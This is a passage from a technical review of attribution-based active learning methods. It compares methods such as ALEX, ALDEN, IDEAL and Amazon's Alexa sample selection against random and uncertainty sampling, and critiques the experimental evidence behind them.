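Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, study the best possible case mathematically. A learner tries to identify an unknown rule that assigns one of two labels to each input. It chooses an input and asks an oracle for its label. The oracle also returns a contrasting example, which is the closest input with the opposite *true* label. The learner knows how the oracle chooses. The table shows how many questions the learner needs in the worst case, with and without the contrasting examples:

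| Unknown rule | Labels only | With the closest contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cut-off between 0 and 1, to within ε | Grows with log(1/ε) | 1 |
| A box in k dimensions, to within ε | Grows with k log(1/ε) | 2 |
| A set of features, out of m, that must all be present | m | 1 |
| The same, plus an extra feature that reverses the label | m | m |
| Whether an odd number of certain features, out of m, are present | m | m − 1 or m |

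The learner can find the cut-off with one question, because the closest point with the opposite label is always at the cut-off. To find the required features, the learner asks about an input that has none of the m features, and the closest positive example has exactly the required ones.

Contrasting examples no longer reduce the number of questions needed when the closest contrast is uninformative. If sarcasm is the extra feature that reverses the label, the oracle can answer every question with a sarcastic version of the review it was asked about, which reveals nothing about the other features. Decision lists, which check features one at a time and stop at the first that applies, can be far harder to identify. With 20 features, identifying one can take at least 262,143 questions even with contrasting examples, if distance means the number of features that differ.

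The contrasting examples also need to be close to the input in question. If the oracle may return *any* input with the opposite label, the contrasts help little more than being able to request one positive and one negative example. For any measure of distance on a finite set of inputs, the minimum number of questions is half the number of mistakes that the best learner would make, in the worst case, if it predicted the label of every input in an order of its choice and learned the right answer after each prediction.

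The large savings don't carry over to conflicting pairs, partly because the oracle uses true labels. The two texts in a conflicting pair lie on opposite sides of the model's current boundary, which may be in the wrong place. To imitate the oracle, a person would have to find or write the closest text with a different correct label. Margatina and colleagues leave open whether such contrasts would work better than theirs.

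The learner in the theory also uses information about how the oracle chose its example. If the learner queries 0.2 and receives 0.7 as the closest contrast, it can infer that the cut-off is at 0.7. Training a classifier on those two labelled points would only place the cut-off somewhere between them. A team that selects data through conflicting pairs gets only labels from its annotators, so the "labels only" column applies to it. For the cut-off, the best strategy in that column is to keep querying the midpoint between the nearest known positive and negative points, which uncertainty sampling would also select.

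## What other ways of choosing examples from attributions have been tried?

The conflicting-pairs strategy starts with inputs that have similar attributions, whereas most other attribution-based query strategies look for differences. Some choose pool examples whose attributions are unlike those of the labelled examples, and others choose examples whose heatmaps miss the region an expert would point to. For its Alexa assistant, Amazon looked for words that had misled the model.

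### Unfamiliar attributions

A new label is most useful if it teaches the model something that earlier labels couldn't. Mondal and Ganguly (2020), in *ALEX*, try to find such examples by looking for images in which the model relies on unfamiliar regions. Each round works like this:

1. Shortlist the pool images for which the model gives its top class the lowest probability. The shortlist is three times as long as the labelling budget.
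2. Compute SHAP scores for the shortlisted images and for the labelled set S. Call the scores for an image e(x).
3. Average each shortlisted image's divergence from the labelled images:

$$\bar d(u) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(e(u)\,\|\,e(x)\big)$$

4. Label the images with the highest averages.

Suppose that an image has three regions, and that in a labelled image they account for 80%, 10% and 10% of the attribution. A candidate with 70%, 20% and 10% has a divergence of 0.05, while one with 10%, 10% and 80% has a divergence of 1.46. ALEX would prefer the second. (SHAP scores can be negative, whereas KL divergence needs probabilities. The paper doesn't explain how it converts one into the other.)

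Mondal and Ganguly tested ALEX on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They started with one, five or ten labelled images per class and ended with about ten times as many. These are the final accuracies in percent:

| | MNIST, 1 per class | MNIST, 5 | MNIST, 10 | Fashion, 1 per class | Fashion, 5 | Fashion, 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 52.94 | 77.53 | 83.68 | 50.89 | 60.51 | 74.76 |
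| Least confidence | 53.55 | 81.36 | 85.33 | 63.27 | 69.02 | 77.24 |
| Margin | 57.76 | 80.85 | 85.19 | 49.70 | 72.40 | 76.62 |
| Least similar to labelled images | 58.48 | 83.62 | 87.33 | 51.90 | 71.79 | 77.72 |
| ALEX | 60.64 | 83.62 | 88.11 | 64.91 | 68.45 | 78.87 |

ALEX comes first in four columns, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and ties for first in another. In the remaining column, Fashion-MNIST with five images per class, three other rules beat it, and margin sampling is four points ahead.

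The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, but the table suggests they vary a lot. Least confidence and margin sampling are closely related rules, yet on Fashion-MNIST least confidence is 13.6 points ahead with one image per class and 3.4 points behind with five. If chance can produce differences like these, it can also produce a two-point lead.

It is also unclear how much the SHAP scores contribute. ALEX first finds uncertain images and then uses the scores to pick varied ones among them, but any measure of variety might work just as well. Mondal and Ganguly could have checked this by choosing from the same uncertain images based on differences in the raw pixels. They also hoped ALEX would lead to models with more sensible explanations, but their evidence is a handful of sample heatmaps.

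*Deep Active Learning by Model Interpretability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to look for varied attributions. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, which means that within a small region of the input space, the network behaves exactly like a linear formula whose coefficients are the gradient. Inputs with very different gradients therefore fall under different formulas, and each formula needs some labelled examples.

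In their example, the data has two features, and class 1 becomes more likely as the product of the features increases. The points (3, 1) and (−3, −1) both have a product of 3, so each has a 95% chance of being in class 1. But increasing the first feature raises that chance at the first point and lowers it at the second. Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the two points, even though their gradients point in opposite directions.

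The DAMI method repeatedly picks the unlabelled example whose gradient vector is furthest from that of its nearest labelled example. It did better than random sampling and four other strategies on four tabular datasets. Its advantage was largest when 15% to 35% of the training data had labels. The paper shows these results only as curves.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Active Learning for Text Classification with Diverse Interpretations*, adapted the idea to text. Their method, ALDEN, estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction by multiplying two lists of numbers: the word's *embedding*, which represents the word inside the model, and the gradient of the prediction with respect to that embedding. For word j of text i,

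$$I_{ij} = \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial e_{ij}} \cdot e_{ij}$$

ALDEN then compares this contribution with the contributions of the same word in the labelled texts, and keeps the smallest difference. (If the word doesn't occur there, ALDEN uses the word with the most similar embedding.) The text's score is the largest value among its words:

$$D(x_i) = \max_j \; \min_{m} \; |I_{ij} - I_m|$$

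where m runs over the labelled uses of word j. ALDEN picks the text with the highest score, adds it to the labelled set and repeats.

For example, suppose "sick" contributes −0.40 and −0.35 to "positive" in two labelled restaurant reviews, but +0.40 in a concert review from the pool. The smallest difference between the concert review's value and the labelled ones is 0.75, so the concert review scores at least that. One word with an unusual contribution is enough for a high score, so longer texts have more chances to get one.

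The tests used two datasets of about 10,000 sentences each: Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences, and MR, which contains movie reviews. The researchers trained two kinds of network, an LSTM, which reads the words in order, and a CNN, which looks for short phrases. They started with labels for 2% of the training data and added 2% per round until they reached 50%. The table shows the normalised area under the curve of accuracy against the number of labels, so a higher value means better accuracy over the whole process:

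| | Subj, LSTM | Subj, CNN | MR, LSTM | MR, CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0.688 | 0.658 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
| Best of four other strategies | 0.757 | 0.775 | 0.645 | 0.659 |
| ALDEN | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.700 | 0.746 |

These are medians of ten runs, and ALDEN wins every comparison by a clear margin, which is better evidence than ALEX's. But neither paper by Liu and co-workers compares its method with plain entropy or margin sampling. That omission matters because ALDEN may partly measure uncertainty. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.03 at p = 0.97. If ALDEN uses the gradient of the probability, every word in a confidently classified text has a small contribution. Such a text rarely stands out, so ALDEN probably favours uncertain texts.

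ALDEN's selection rule is nearly the opposite of the conflict formula. The opposite signs of "sick" make the concert review less likely to form a conflicting pair with either restaurant review, but they make ALDEN more likely to select it for labelling, because the existing labels don't cover this use of the word.

ALDEN is also unlikely to find the sarcastic restaurant review, which the model gets wrong because it processes sarcasm the same way as sincere praise. If "like" contributes +0.50 there and about +0.50 in the labelled sincere reviews, its ALDEN score is close to zero.

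### The shape of the heatmap

Mahapatra (2021), in *Interpretability-Driven Sample Selection Using Self Supervised Learning For Disease Classification And Segmentation*, scores each heatmap without comparing individual pixels across images. The method, IDEAL, uses Deep Taylor heatmaps, which come from a close relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. Mahapatra tried three ways to turn a heatmap into a score:

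- *Kurtosis.* This statistic is high when a few values are far from all the rest. For n pixels with values v, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

- *Radiomics.* Radiomics describes medical images with standard statistics. The best version ranks the heatmaps by four of them (kurtosis, skewness, entropy and total energy) and adds up the ranks.
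- *A self-supervised score.* A neural network compresses each heatmap into 32 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the heatmaps into ten groups. Annotators label the most typical image in each group. Mahapatra adds each of these images to the training data, measures how much the classifier improves on a validation set, and ranks the groups by improvement. Another classifier then learns to predict this rank from the 32 numbers.

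IDEAL picks images whose heatmaps have high kurtosis. If 1 pixel in 100 is bright and the rest are dark, the kurtosis is 98. If half are bright, it is 1. The location of the bright pixels doesn't affect the kurtosis, so a small spot on a hospital's tag scores as high as one on the lung. The idea came from comparing the heatmaps of images that an uncertainty method had rated as more or less informative, so kurtosis may work partly as a substitute for uncertainty.

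The main experiment used 1,036 chest X-rays to train a classifier for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows how much of the training data each rule needed to match a classifier trained on all of it, and the AUC that each rule reached in the end:

| | Share of training data needed | Final AUC |
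| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised score | 33% | 0.978 |
| Radiomics, best version | 37% | 0.954 |
| Kurtosis | 44% | 0.934 |
| Uncertainty | 53% | 0.910 |
| Training on all the data | – | 0.864 |

The last row is odd because a classifier trained on all the data did much worse than classifiers that received images from the same training set in a chosen order. Mahapatra suggests that early examples have more influence on training and cites other studies that found something similar. If so, part of the benefit comes from the order of training rather than from the choice of images to label. The savings are also hard to interpret because the first column measures how soon each rule reaches a low target.

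The self-supervised score has another advantage over the uncertainty rule because it uses validation labels to learn which heatmaps belong to useful images, while the uncertainty rule chooses images without those labels. The ranking of the ten groups is probably noisy, because each group's rank depends on adding one image and measuring the effect on about 100 validation images.

For IDEAL, Mahapatra also applied the same scores to the original X-rays instead of the heatmaps, a test missing from the work on ALEX and ALDEN. Each score did worse on the X-rays, which suggests that the heatmaps contribute something useful that isn't obvious from the images alone. The methods ranked similarly on pneumonia and when Grad-CAM replaced Deep Taylor, although every AUC was lower with Grad-CAM.

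In a small check of whether the chosen images are harder, a radiologist diagnosed 50 images with high scores and 50 with low scores, without knowing which were which. The radiologist took slightly longer on the high-scoring images (4.0 seconds on average, compared with 3.4) but got more of them right (41, compared with 36). With so few images, that difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

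### Heatmaps in the wrong place

Purely automatic rules can't know which parts of an input *should* matter. Two 2026 papers from the same research group add this knowledge in the form of masks, which are outlines or boxes that experts drew around the abnormality in each medical image. The papers are Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, from January, and Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, from February. Both use the same score:

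$$\text{score}(x) = \lambda H(x) + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \frac{2\,|G \cap M|}{|G| + |M|}\right)$$

H is the entropy of the prediction, G is the Grad-CAM heatmap and M is the expert's mask. The part in large brackets measures misalignment. It is 0 if the heatmap and the mask match perfectly and 1 if they don't overlap. The weight λ sets the balance between uncertainty and misalignment. If the heatmap covers 100 pixels, the mask covers 40 and they share 30, the misalignment is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57.

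This is close to what the practitioner does when she sees "like" underlined in a one-star review. In principle, the rule can find a prediction that is confident, and perhaps even correct, but made for a bad reason. However, misalignment also depends on the relative sizes of the heatmap and the abnormality. Suppose a tumour covers 40 pixels and a blurry heatmap covers those and 360 pixels around them. The heatmap is in the right place, but the misalignment is 0.82. Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse, so the rule will tend to select images with small abnormalities regardless of which region the model uses. A heatmap can also highlight a region that the model doesn't rely on, as the planted-fault tests showed.

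The February paper starts with 150 random labelled images and adds 60 in each of seven rounds, for a total of 570. These are the accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over five runs:

| | Random sampling | Entropy and misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BraTS (brain tumours, MRI) | 58.0 ± 3.5 | 77.2 ± 1.4 |
| VinDr-CXR (chest X-rays) | 45.5 ± 3.5 | 52.4 ± 2.4 |
| SIIM-COVID (chest X-rays) | 38.3 ± 3.8 | 52.7 ± 2.7 |

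The gains are large, but random sampling is the only other selection rule in the comparison. Entropy alone might have produced much of the improvement. Uddin and colleagues state that neither criterion is enough by itself, but they tried λ values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and did not test entropy alone (λ = 1) or misalignment alone (λ = 0).

The January paper did test both, with 680 labelled images:

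| Accuracy, % | Random sampling | Entropy alone | Misalignment alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BraTS | 58.01 | 72.25 | 71.57 | 76.85 |
| VinDr-CXR | 45.49 | 48.36 | 49.71 | 52.37 |

On the brain scans, entropy alone achieves about three-quarters of the combined rule's gain over random sampling. Adding misalignment brings another 4.6 points there and 4.0 points on the X-rays. This extra gain may be partly chance, because the combined rule's results have standard deviations of 4.1 and 4.8 points. But misalignment alone does about as well as entropy alone, so it does seem to find useful images.

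The reported numbers also have problems. The January experiment started with 200 images and added 120 in each of four rounds, a different design from February's. Yet the two papers report identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for random sampling on all three datasets and for the combined rule on both X-ray datasets. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely, and a reader can't tell which design produced the figures. The February paper also reports that the rule raised AUC on the brain scans by 18.68 points, but its table shows a rise of 11.68.

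One of its examples is also doubtful. Uddin and colleagues present an X-ray with a score of 1.019 as a confident prediction with a misplaced heatmap. Misalignment can't exceed 1, so with their weights the entropy must be at least 1.03. With three classes, the model gave its top class a probability of at most about 76%. An entropy rule might well have picked this image too.

The greatest practical obstacle is that the rule requires a mask for every image in the pool before it can choose which images to label. Drawing a mask usually takes an expert longer than naming a class. In the brain-scan dataset, the classes describe which part of the tumour is dominant, so an expert who has outlined the parts has probably done most of the labelling already. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is for choosing a small training set from a collection that already has masks. This is a different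 problem from saving annotators' time on a new pool.

### Asking for corrected explanations

An alternative is to ask for the expert's view only after choosing the example. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, do this for networks that classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. All the class labels are known from the start. What the system requests from the user is a corrected explanation, a list of the nodes that the model should rely on. The model then trains with a penalty for relying on the others:

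$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where sⱼ is the gradient for node j, and eⱼ is 1 if the node is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If the model relies only on irrelevant nodes, the penalty is 1.

The study compares four ways to choose which explanations to correct:

- random sampling
- the highest entropy over classes, which is ordinary entropy sampling
- the highest entropy over nodes, which picks graphs where the attribution is spread evenly
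- the lowest entropy over nodes, which picks graphs where the attribution is concentrated on a few nodes

The last two are based on opposite guesses about what a shortcut looks like. An evenly spread attribution may mean that the model's prediction has no clear basis. But a concentrated attribution may mean that the model has learned a shortcut, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. IDEAL's kurtosis rule also favours concentrated attributions.

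The researchers planted shortcuts in two datasets. One contains artificial graphs in which nodes of a certain colour give away the class. The other contains handwritten digits converted to graphs of image patches, with patches in two corners coloured according to the digit. The test data don't have these clues. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged here over the four types of network in the study:

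| | Artificial graphs (2 classes) | Digits (10 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 59.9 | 28.0 |
| Highest class entropy | 63.0 | 24.3 |
| Highest node entropy | 58.9 | 28.7 |
| Lowest node entropy | 59.3 | 28.3 |

Choosing by explanation worked almost exactly as well as choosing at random. The lowest-node-entropy rule, which Younesian and colleagues describe as the most consistent, did best on three of the eight combinations of network and dataset, while random sampling did best on two. On the artificial graphs, the standard deviation over five runs was as high as 27 points. The researchers also set the learning rate and the penalty weight separately for each strategy, so some of the differences may come from tuning.

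The study involved no users and instead used the ground-truth explanations as corrections, which were available because the researchers had built the datasets. A real user might overlook a shortcut or not know which nodes matter. Younesian and colleagues say that a user doesn't need to know the true cause as long as she can reject obvious shortcuts. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

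### Words that misled the model

Schroedl, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Large-Scale Conversational Assistants using Model Interpretation based Training Sample Selection*, describe a system that Amazon tested on live Alexa traffic. It begins with known mistakes, and its goal is to find training examples that would correct them:

1. Run the current model on a labelled validation set and keep the requests that it misclassifies.
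2. Use integrated gradients to score each word twice, once for the true class and once for the wrongly predicted class.
3. Give each word a total for the true class. Add the amount by which it counted against that class and the amount by which it supported the wrong one, over all the mistakes.
4. Score each candidate request by adding up the totals of its words for the candidate's own class.
5. Add the requests with the highest scores to the training data.

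In one mistake, the model classified "tell us a bedtime story" as a request for information instead of books. These are the attributions and the resulting totals:

| | Score for "books" (true) | Score for "information" (predicted) | Total for "books" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tell | −0.61 | +3.29 | 3.90 |
| us | −1.01 | +0.64 | 1.65 |
| a | +0.37 | +0.93 | 0.93 |
| bedtime | −2.85 | +3.27 | 6.12 |
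| story | +7.82 | −3.80 | 0 |

"Story" scores zero because the model already handles it correctly. "Bedtime" contributed most to the errors, so the system looks for requests in the "books" class that contain it. With these totals, "read me a bedtime story" would score at least 7.05. This resembles the practitioner's own search. Because it starts from true labels, it can respond to confident mistakes that uncertainty rules miss.

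A simple sum can fill the training data with requests that contain the same few words. A second version therefore divides a word's total by two after the system selects one request with that word, by three after it selects two, and so on.

Amazon's candidates were uncommon requests after which the user had seemed satisfied, for example because nobody interrupted or repeated the request. The labels were the model's own predictions, not annotators' judgments. A successful second attempt after a failed one counted as stronger evidence. These labels cost almost nothing but are noisy, since people often ignore a wrong answer.

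It also limits which faults the system can repair. Suppose a similar system found that the word "like" had caused a review classifier to label a sarcastic review "positive". The system would look for reviews with "like" in the "negative" class. But if the model had supplied the labels, the sarcastic ones would mostly be in the "positive" class, so the system would instead find reviews such as "I didn't like the food", which the model already classifies correctly.

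The candidates amounted to about 8.5% of the training data, and the system selected enough to enlarge the training data by 0.05%. The table shows the relative change in semantic error rate, which counts mistakes in what the user wants and in details such as names:

| | All requests | Rare requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add all the candidates | +1.74% | +3.13% |
| Add 0.05%, simple sum | −0.27% | −0.45% |
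| Add 0.05%, with the penalty for repeated words | −0.13% | −0.33% |

Only the reductions for rare requests were statistically significant. (*Model Interpretation based Sample Selection in Large-Scale Conversational Assistants*, a short abstract about the same system, reports a reduction of 1.03% for rare requests.) In a live test with randomly assigned users, the retrained models reduced the defect rate by 1.23% overall. This rate estimates how often the assistant fails a user, based on signs such as repeated requests.

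The live test is good evidence that the extra data helped users. But it isn't evidence that attributions were needed to choose the data, because no model was retrained on the same number of candidates chosen at random or by uncertainty. The comparison with adding all the candidates doesn't show this either, because that model was retrained on about 170 times as much noisy data. A small random sample might have avoided most of the harm and brought some of the benefit.

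Schroedl and colleagues also tried the method on two public datasets with correct labels. On Snips, which contains requests to a voice assistant, adding 82 examples changed accuracy from 97.4% to 97.6% with the penalty for repeated words and to 97.1% without it. These changes amount to one or two of the 700 test requests. On AGNews, a set of news stories, adding 64 examples raised accuracy from 92.3% to 92.9% with the penalty and to 92.6% without it. Choosing varied examples helped more here, whereas the simple sum did better on Alexa's own data.

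### Written explanations

Some rules score explanations written in ordinary sentences instead of attributions. In *XAL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a classifier also learns to write a reason for each prediction, using examples from ChatGPT. The rule selects texts for which the prediction is uncertain and the model assigns a low probability to its own written reason. The study separates the benefit of training on explanations from the benefit of choosing data with them, which few other studies do. With 500 labels on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, entropy sampling scored 77.7 (macro-F1, an average of accuracy-like scores for each class). Training on explanations raised this to 80.1, and also using them to choose data raised it to 83.0. Across all six tasks, using explanations to choose data added between 0.7 and 3.3 points with 500 labels. Without the entropy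 term, the rule did worse on all six. *Enhancing the Interpretability of NLI Models Using LLMs and Active Learning Algorithms* (Wang and Liu, 2026) groups pool examples by the meaning of both the text and a written explanation, and later switches to a rule based mainly on uncertainty. However, a language model writes the explanations for the pool with the true labels in its prompt, so the rule uses information that wouldn't normally be available until after the examples had been chosen.

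## Does choosing data by attribution beat random choice and uncertainty sampling?

Nguyen and Ghose seem to have run the only direct test of the conflicting-pair rule, and it was small. They used SST-5, a set of movie-review sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a pre-trained network, turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries) predicted the grade. Partition SHAP explained the predictions.

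The classifier started with 100 labelled sentences and a pool of 2,900. In each round, the rule generated explanations for up to 200 sentences and chose 200 for labelling. Nguyen and Ghose compared the rule with random, entropy and margin sampling over four runs, measuring macro-F1 on 2,000 other sentences.

The rule beat random, entropy and margin sampling in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Entropy and margin sampling were not significantly better than random sampling. The levelling off may reflect the size of the pool, which holds only fourteen and a half batches, so all the strategies would eventually have nearly the same training data. The early rounds matter most, and the first batch alone triples the number of labels.

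Nguyen and Ghose describe these results as initial and promising. Nobody appears to have published a replication since.

### What the SST-5 test leaves open

The test covers one dataset and one model. The sample of 200 was also 7% of the starting pool, but it would be 0.02% of a pool of a million.

The tuning may have given the rule an unfair advantage over random sampling. Nguyen and Ghose tuned SHAP's settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. Each setting can select a different batch, so the objective as written amounts to training the model on several batches and keeping the one that gives the best performance, whereas random sampling draws only one batch.

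The search over explainer settings could matter a lot, because it gives the method several tries. If macro-F1 varies between random batches with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten random batches beats the average by about 1.5 points, even though no explanations were used to choose it. The real advantage would be smaller, because a small validation set identifies the best batch only roughly. The paper doesn't report how many settings the search tried. Giving random sampling the same number of tries, or fixing the explainer's settings in advance, would remove this advantage.

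The most useful missing comparison is a version of the rule without attributions. A version based on plain word overlap would leave them out of the similarity matrix A:

$$A_{ij} = x'_i \cdot x'_j$$

For text, this counts the distinct words the two inputs share. The rest of the rule, including the search of the pool, would stay the same.

Suppose two reviews have different predicted labels and share only the word "great", which scores 0.40 in both. Another two also have different predicted labels and share "the", "was" and "we", which each score 0.01 in both. Using attributions, the similarity is 0.16 for the first pair and 0.0003 for the second. Using word overlap, it is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, so the second pair counts as the bigger conflict. If both versions of the rule train equally good classifiers, the attributions contribute nothing, and any advantage over random sampling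 comes from another part of the rule, such as its preference for long texts. If the version with attributions trains a better classifier, the difference is due to the attributions.

The difference might well be small, because both versions search the pool by raw features. A third version that weights all 200 sentences equally would show whether looking for conflicts helps.

### A larger benchmark, without attributions

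A year later, the same two researchers tested how often active learning beats random sampling in text classification. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, combined five datasets, seven types of model, five strategies and two batch sizes, which makes 350 configurations, and ran each three times. One of the five strategies was random sampling. The others were:

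- margin sampling
- Contrastive Active Learning (CAL), which looks for texts whose predictions differ from those of similar texts
- DAL, which trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled texts and picks the ones that look most unlabelled
- REAL, which groups the pool into clusters and picks texts whose predicted label differs from the majority in their cluster

None of these uses attributions. Ghose and Nguyen note that CAL resembles their earlier rule, but they didn't include the rule itself.

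Each run started with 200 or 500 random labels from a pool of 20,000 texts and added the same number per round until it reached 5,000. The researchers then calculated how far each strategy's macro-F1 was above or below that of random sampling, in percent:

$$\delta = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{strategy}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{random}}}$$

| | Share of cases worse than random | Mean change when not worse | Mean change overall |
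| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All strategies and models | 51.82% | +0.89% | −0.74% |
| Margin sampling | 38.45% | +0.97% | −0.25% |
| REAL | 43.10% | +0.89% | −0.34% |
| CAL | 55.60% | +0.81% | −1.07% |
| DAL | 70.12% | +0.82% | −1.29% |
| Linear support vector machine with Universal Sentence Encoder | 61.57% | +0.46% | −0.64% |
| RoBERTa | 7.71% | +1.29% | +1.01% |

The losses were larger than the gains. The overall mean of −0.74% implies that active learning lost about 2.3% on average when it did worse. Margin sampling did at least as well as random sampling more than 60% of the time, but its mean was still slightly negative.

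Many of the losses came when labels were few, which is when a good choice of data should matter most. By 5,000 labels, the strategies gave nearly the same results. Whether active learning helped depended more on the type of model than on the strategy.

The second-to-last row is the closest to the SST-5 test, which used the same encoder and classifier. In that row, active learning did worse than random sampling in 61.57% of cases. Entropy and margin sampling are therefore unlikely to do well with this kind of model, so it's not very impressive that the conflicting-pair rule beat them on SST-5. Its lead over random sampling is more interesting, because the strategies in the benchmark mostly failed to beat random sampling.

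CAL's results show that a method can do well in one test and badly in others. Ghose and Nguyen closely reproduced its published result on AG News when they copied the original set-up, which used extra labelled data to choose the best version of each model and didn't count these labels as part of the budget. When they counted those labels and tested other models and datasets, CAL did worse than random sampling more often than not. The conflicting-pair rule could easily do worse than random sampling too if it were tested as widely.

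The benchmark is less useful for judging whether a strategy can repair rare faults, because it measures average performance on standard datasets, and in four of the five the classes are equally common. The headline figure also depends on the choice of models. Six of the seven models used fixed text representations and retrained only a simple classifier on top. For those six alone, strategies did worse than random choice in about 59% of cases.

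### Where active learning does help

RoBERTa, a language model that Ghose and Nguyen retrained as a whole in each round, is the exception in the benchmark. With it, active learning did worse than random sampling in only 7.71% of cases, though the average gain was only about 1%. The researchers suggest that a single end-to-end model may be better at identifying informative texts, but they can't rule out that RoBERTa's particular pre-training is responsible.

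Fixed representations may not themselves be the problem. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) tested a linear classifier on fixed representations from seven language models, five of them leading embedding models, across ten text datasets. Entropy sampling, margin sampling and BADGE, which looks for examples that are both uncertain and varied, won between 62% and 74% of their comparisons with other strategies. Margin sampling was usually best on simple tasks, such as sorting news by topic, but rarely on harder ones.

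These results look better than Ghose and Nguyen's partly because a lead of 0.01 points counts as much towards a win rate as a lead of five. Some of the competing strategies were also weak. CoreSet, which spreads its choices as widely as possible, won only 15% of its comparisons.

The gains are also modest for images. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning improved on random sampling by only 1% to 4%, while pre-training and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the labelled images) improved on it by up to 60%. Margin sampling and BADGE still helped a little when added to the best combination of these methods. In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), random sampling scored 69.4 on the CIFAR-10 photos, BADGE and least-confidence sampling both scored 69.6, and CoreSet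 scored 58.7. *ALF* (2026) reports that random sampling was the strongest choice for training models of biological sequences, molecules and materials.

The most striking gains over random sampling come when the class of interest is rare. In *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2026), when labels were scarce, a classifier recognised 92.5% of potentially habitable planets with margin sampling and 45.9% with random sampling, which seldom draws such a planet for labelling. However, margin sampling only helps find rare examples if the model is unsure about them, and it may not be unsure about sarcasm.

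Random sampling can also be much harder to beat when it uses a little prior knowledge of what to look for. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) introduces a strategy for 3D medical scans that beats random sampling on average across 24 settings. But a version of random sampling that takes about two-thirds of its samples from areas containing the structures of interest beat the new strategy in roughly 20% of comparisons. The practitioner with the restaurant reviews could similarly draw at random from one-star reviews that contain words of praise. If she can already describe what she is looking for, choosing reviews by their explanations has to beat this baseline.

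The best strategy for one kind of data may not suit another. On networks of connected items, *ALINC* (2026) found that TypiClust, which picks typical examples from different clusters, beat random sampling in 97.4% of comparisons. Entropy and margin sampling didn't beat random sampling on average.

### What a fair test would need

Benchmarks of active learning often contradict each other. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites three surveys that all found uncertainty-based strategies to be the best, but each recommended a different one. Other surveys found that no strategy consistently beat random sampling. Gonsior and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the many choices behind each experiment. They tested 28 implementations of strategies on 92 datasets, with three types of model, six batch sizes and 100 combinations of starting labels and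 test data, running about 4.6 million experiments in total. Even the choice of software package used to implement a strategy had a surprising influence on the results.

A test of attribution-based selection doesn't have to be that large, but it should meet these conditions:

- It should cover several datasets and models, including a language model that the researchers retrain as a whole.
- It should repeat every strategy many times, including random sampling. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) calls repeated random baselines the minimum standard and cites a finding that random sampling's results differ by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. With four runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the mean. With the 20 runs that Werner and colleagues used, it extends less than half a standard deviation.
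- Every strategy should have the same number of labels and the same number of tries. Labels for tuning the explainer or choosing between models count towards the budget.
- The uncertainty rules should have good probabilities to work with. Ghose and Nguyen *calibrated* most of their models, which means adjusting the probabilities so that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They say that many studies skip this step. The SST-5 paper doesn't mention it.
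- One version of the rule should use word overlap instead of attributions.
- The labels should contain realistic mistakes. Most simulations reveal the correct label whenever a strategy asks for one, whereas *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) used the labels that crowd workers had actually given, and discarded examples that they had declined to label.

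The researchers should also measure performance on the faulty cases separately. If one review in a thousand is sarcastic, a strategy that teaches the model to classify every sarcastic review correctly can raise overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary benchmark would probably miss this improvement, even though it is what the practitioner wanted.

The tests of other attribution-based rules, such as ALDEN, don't meet these conditions either.

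### When a language model can label the data

All these strategies assume that labels are scarce, and most practitioners still thought so in the winter of 2024–25. That winter, *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 138 who had ever lacked labelled data, 94% agreed that a lack of labelled data remained a limiting factor.

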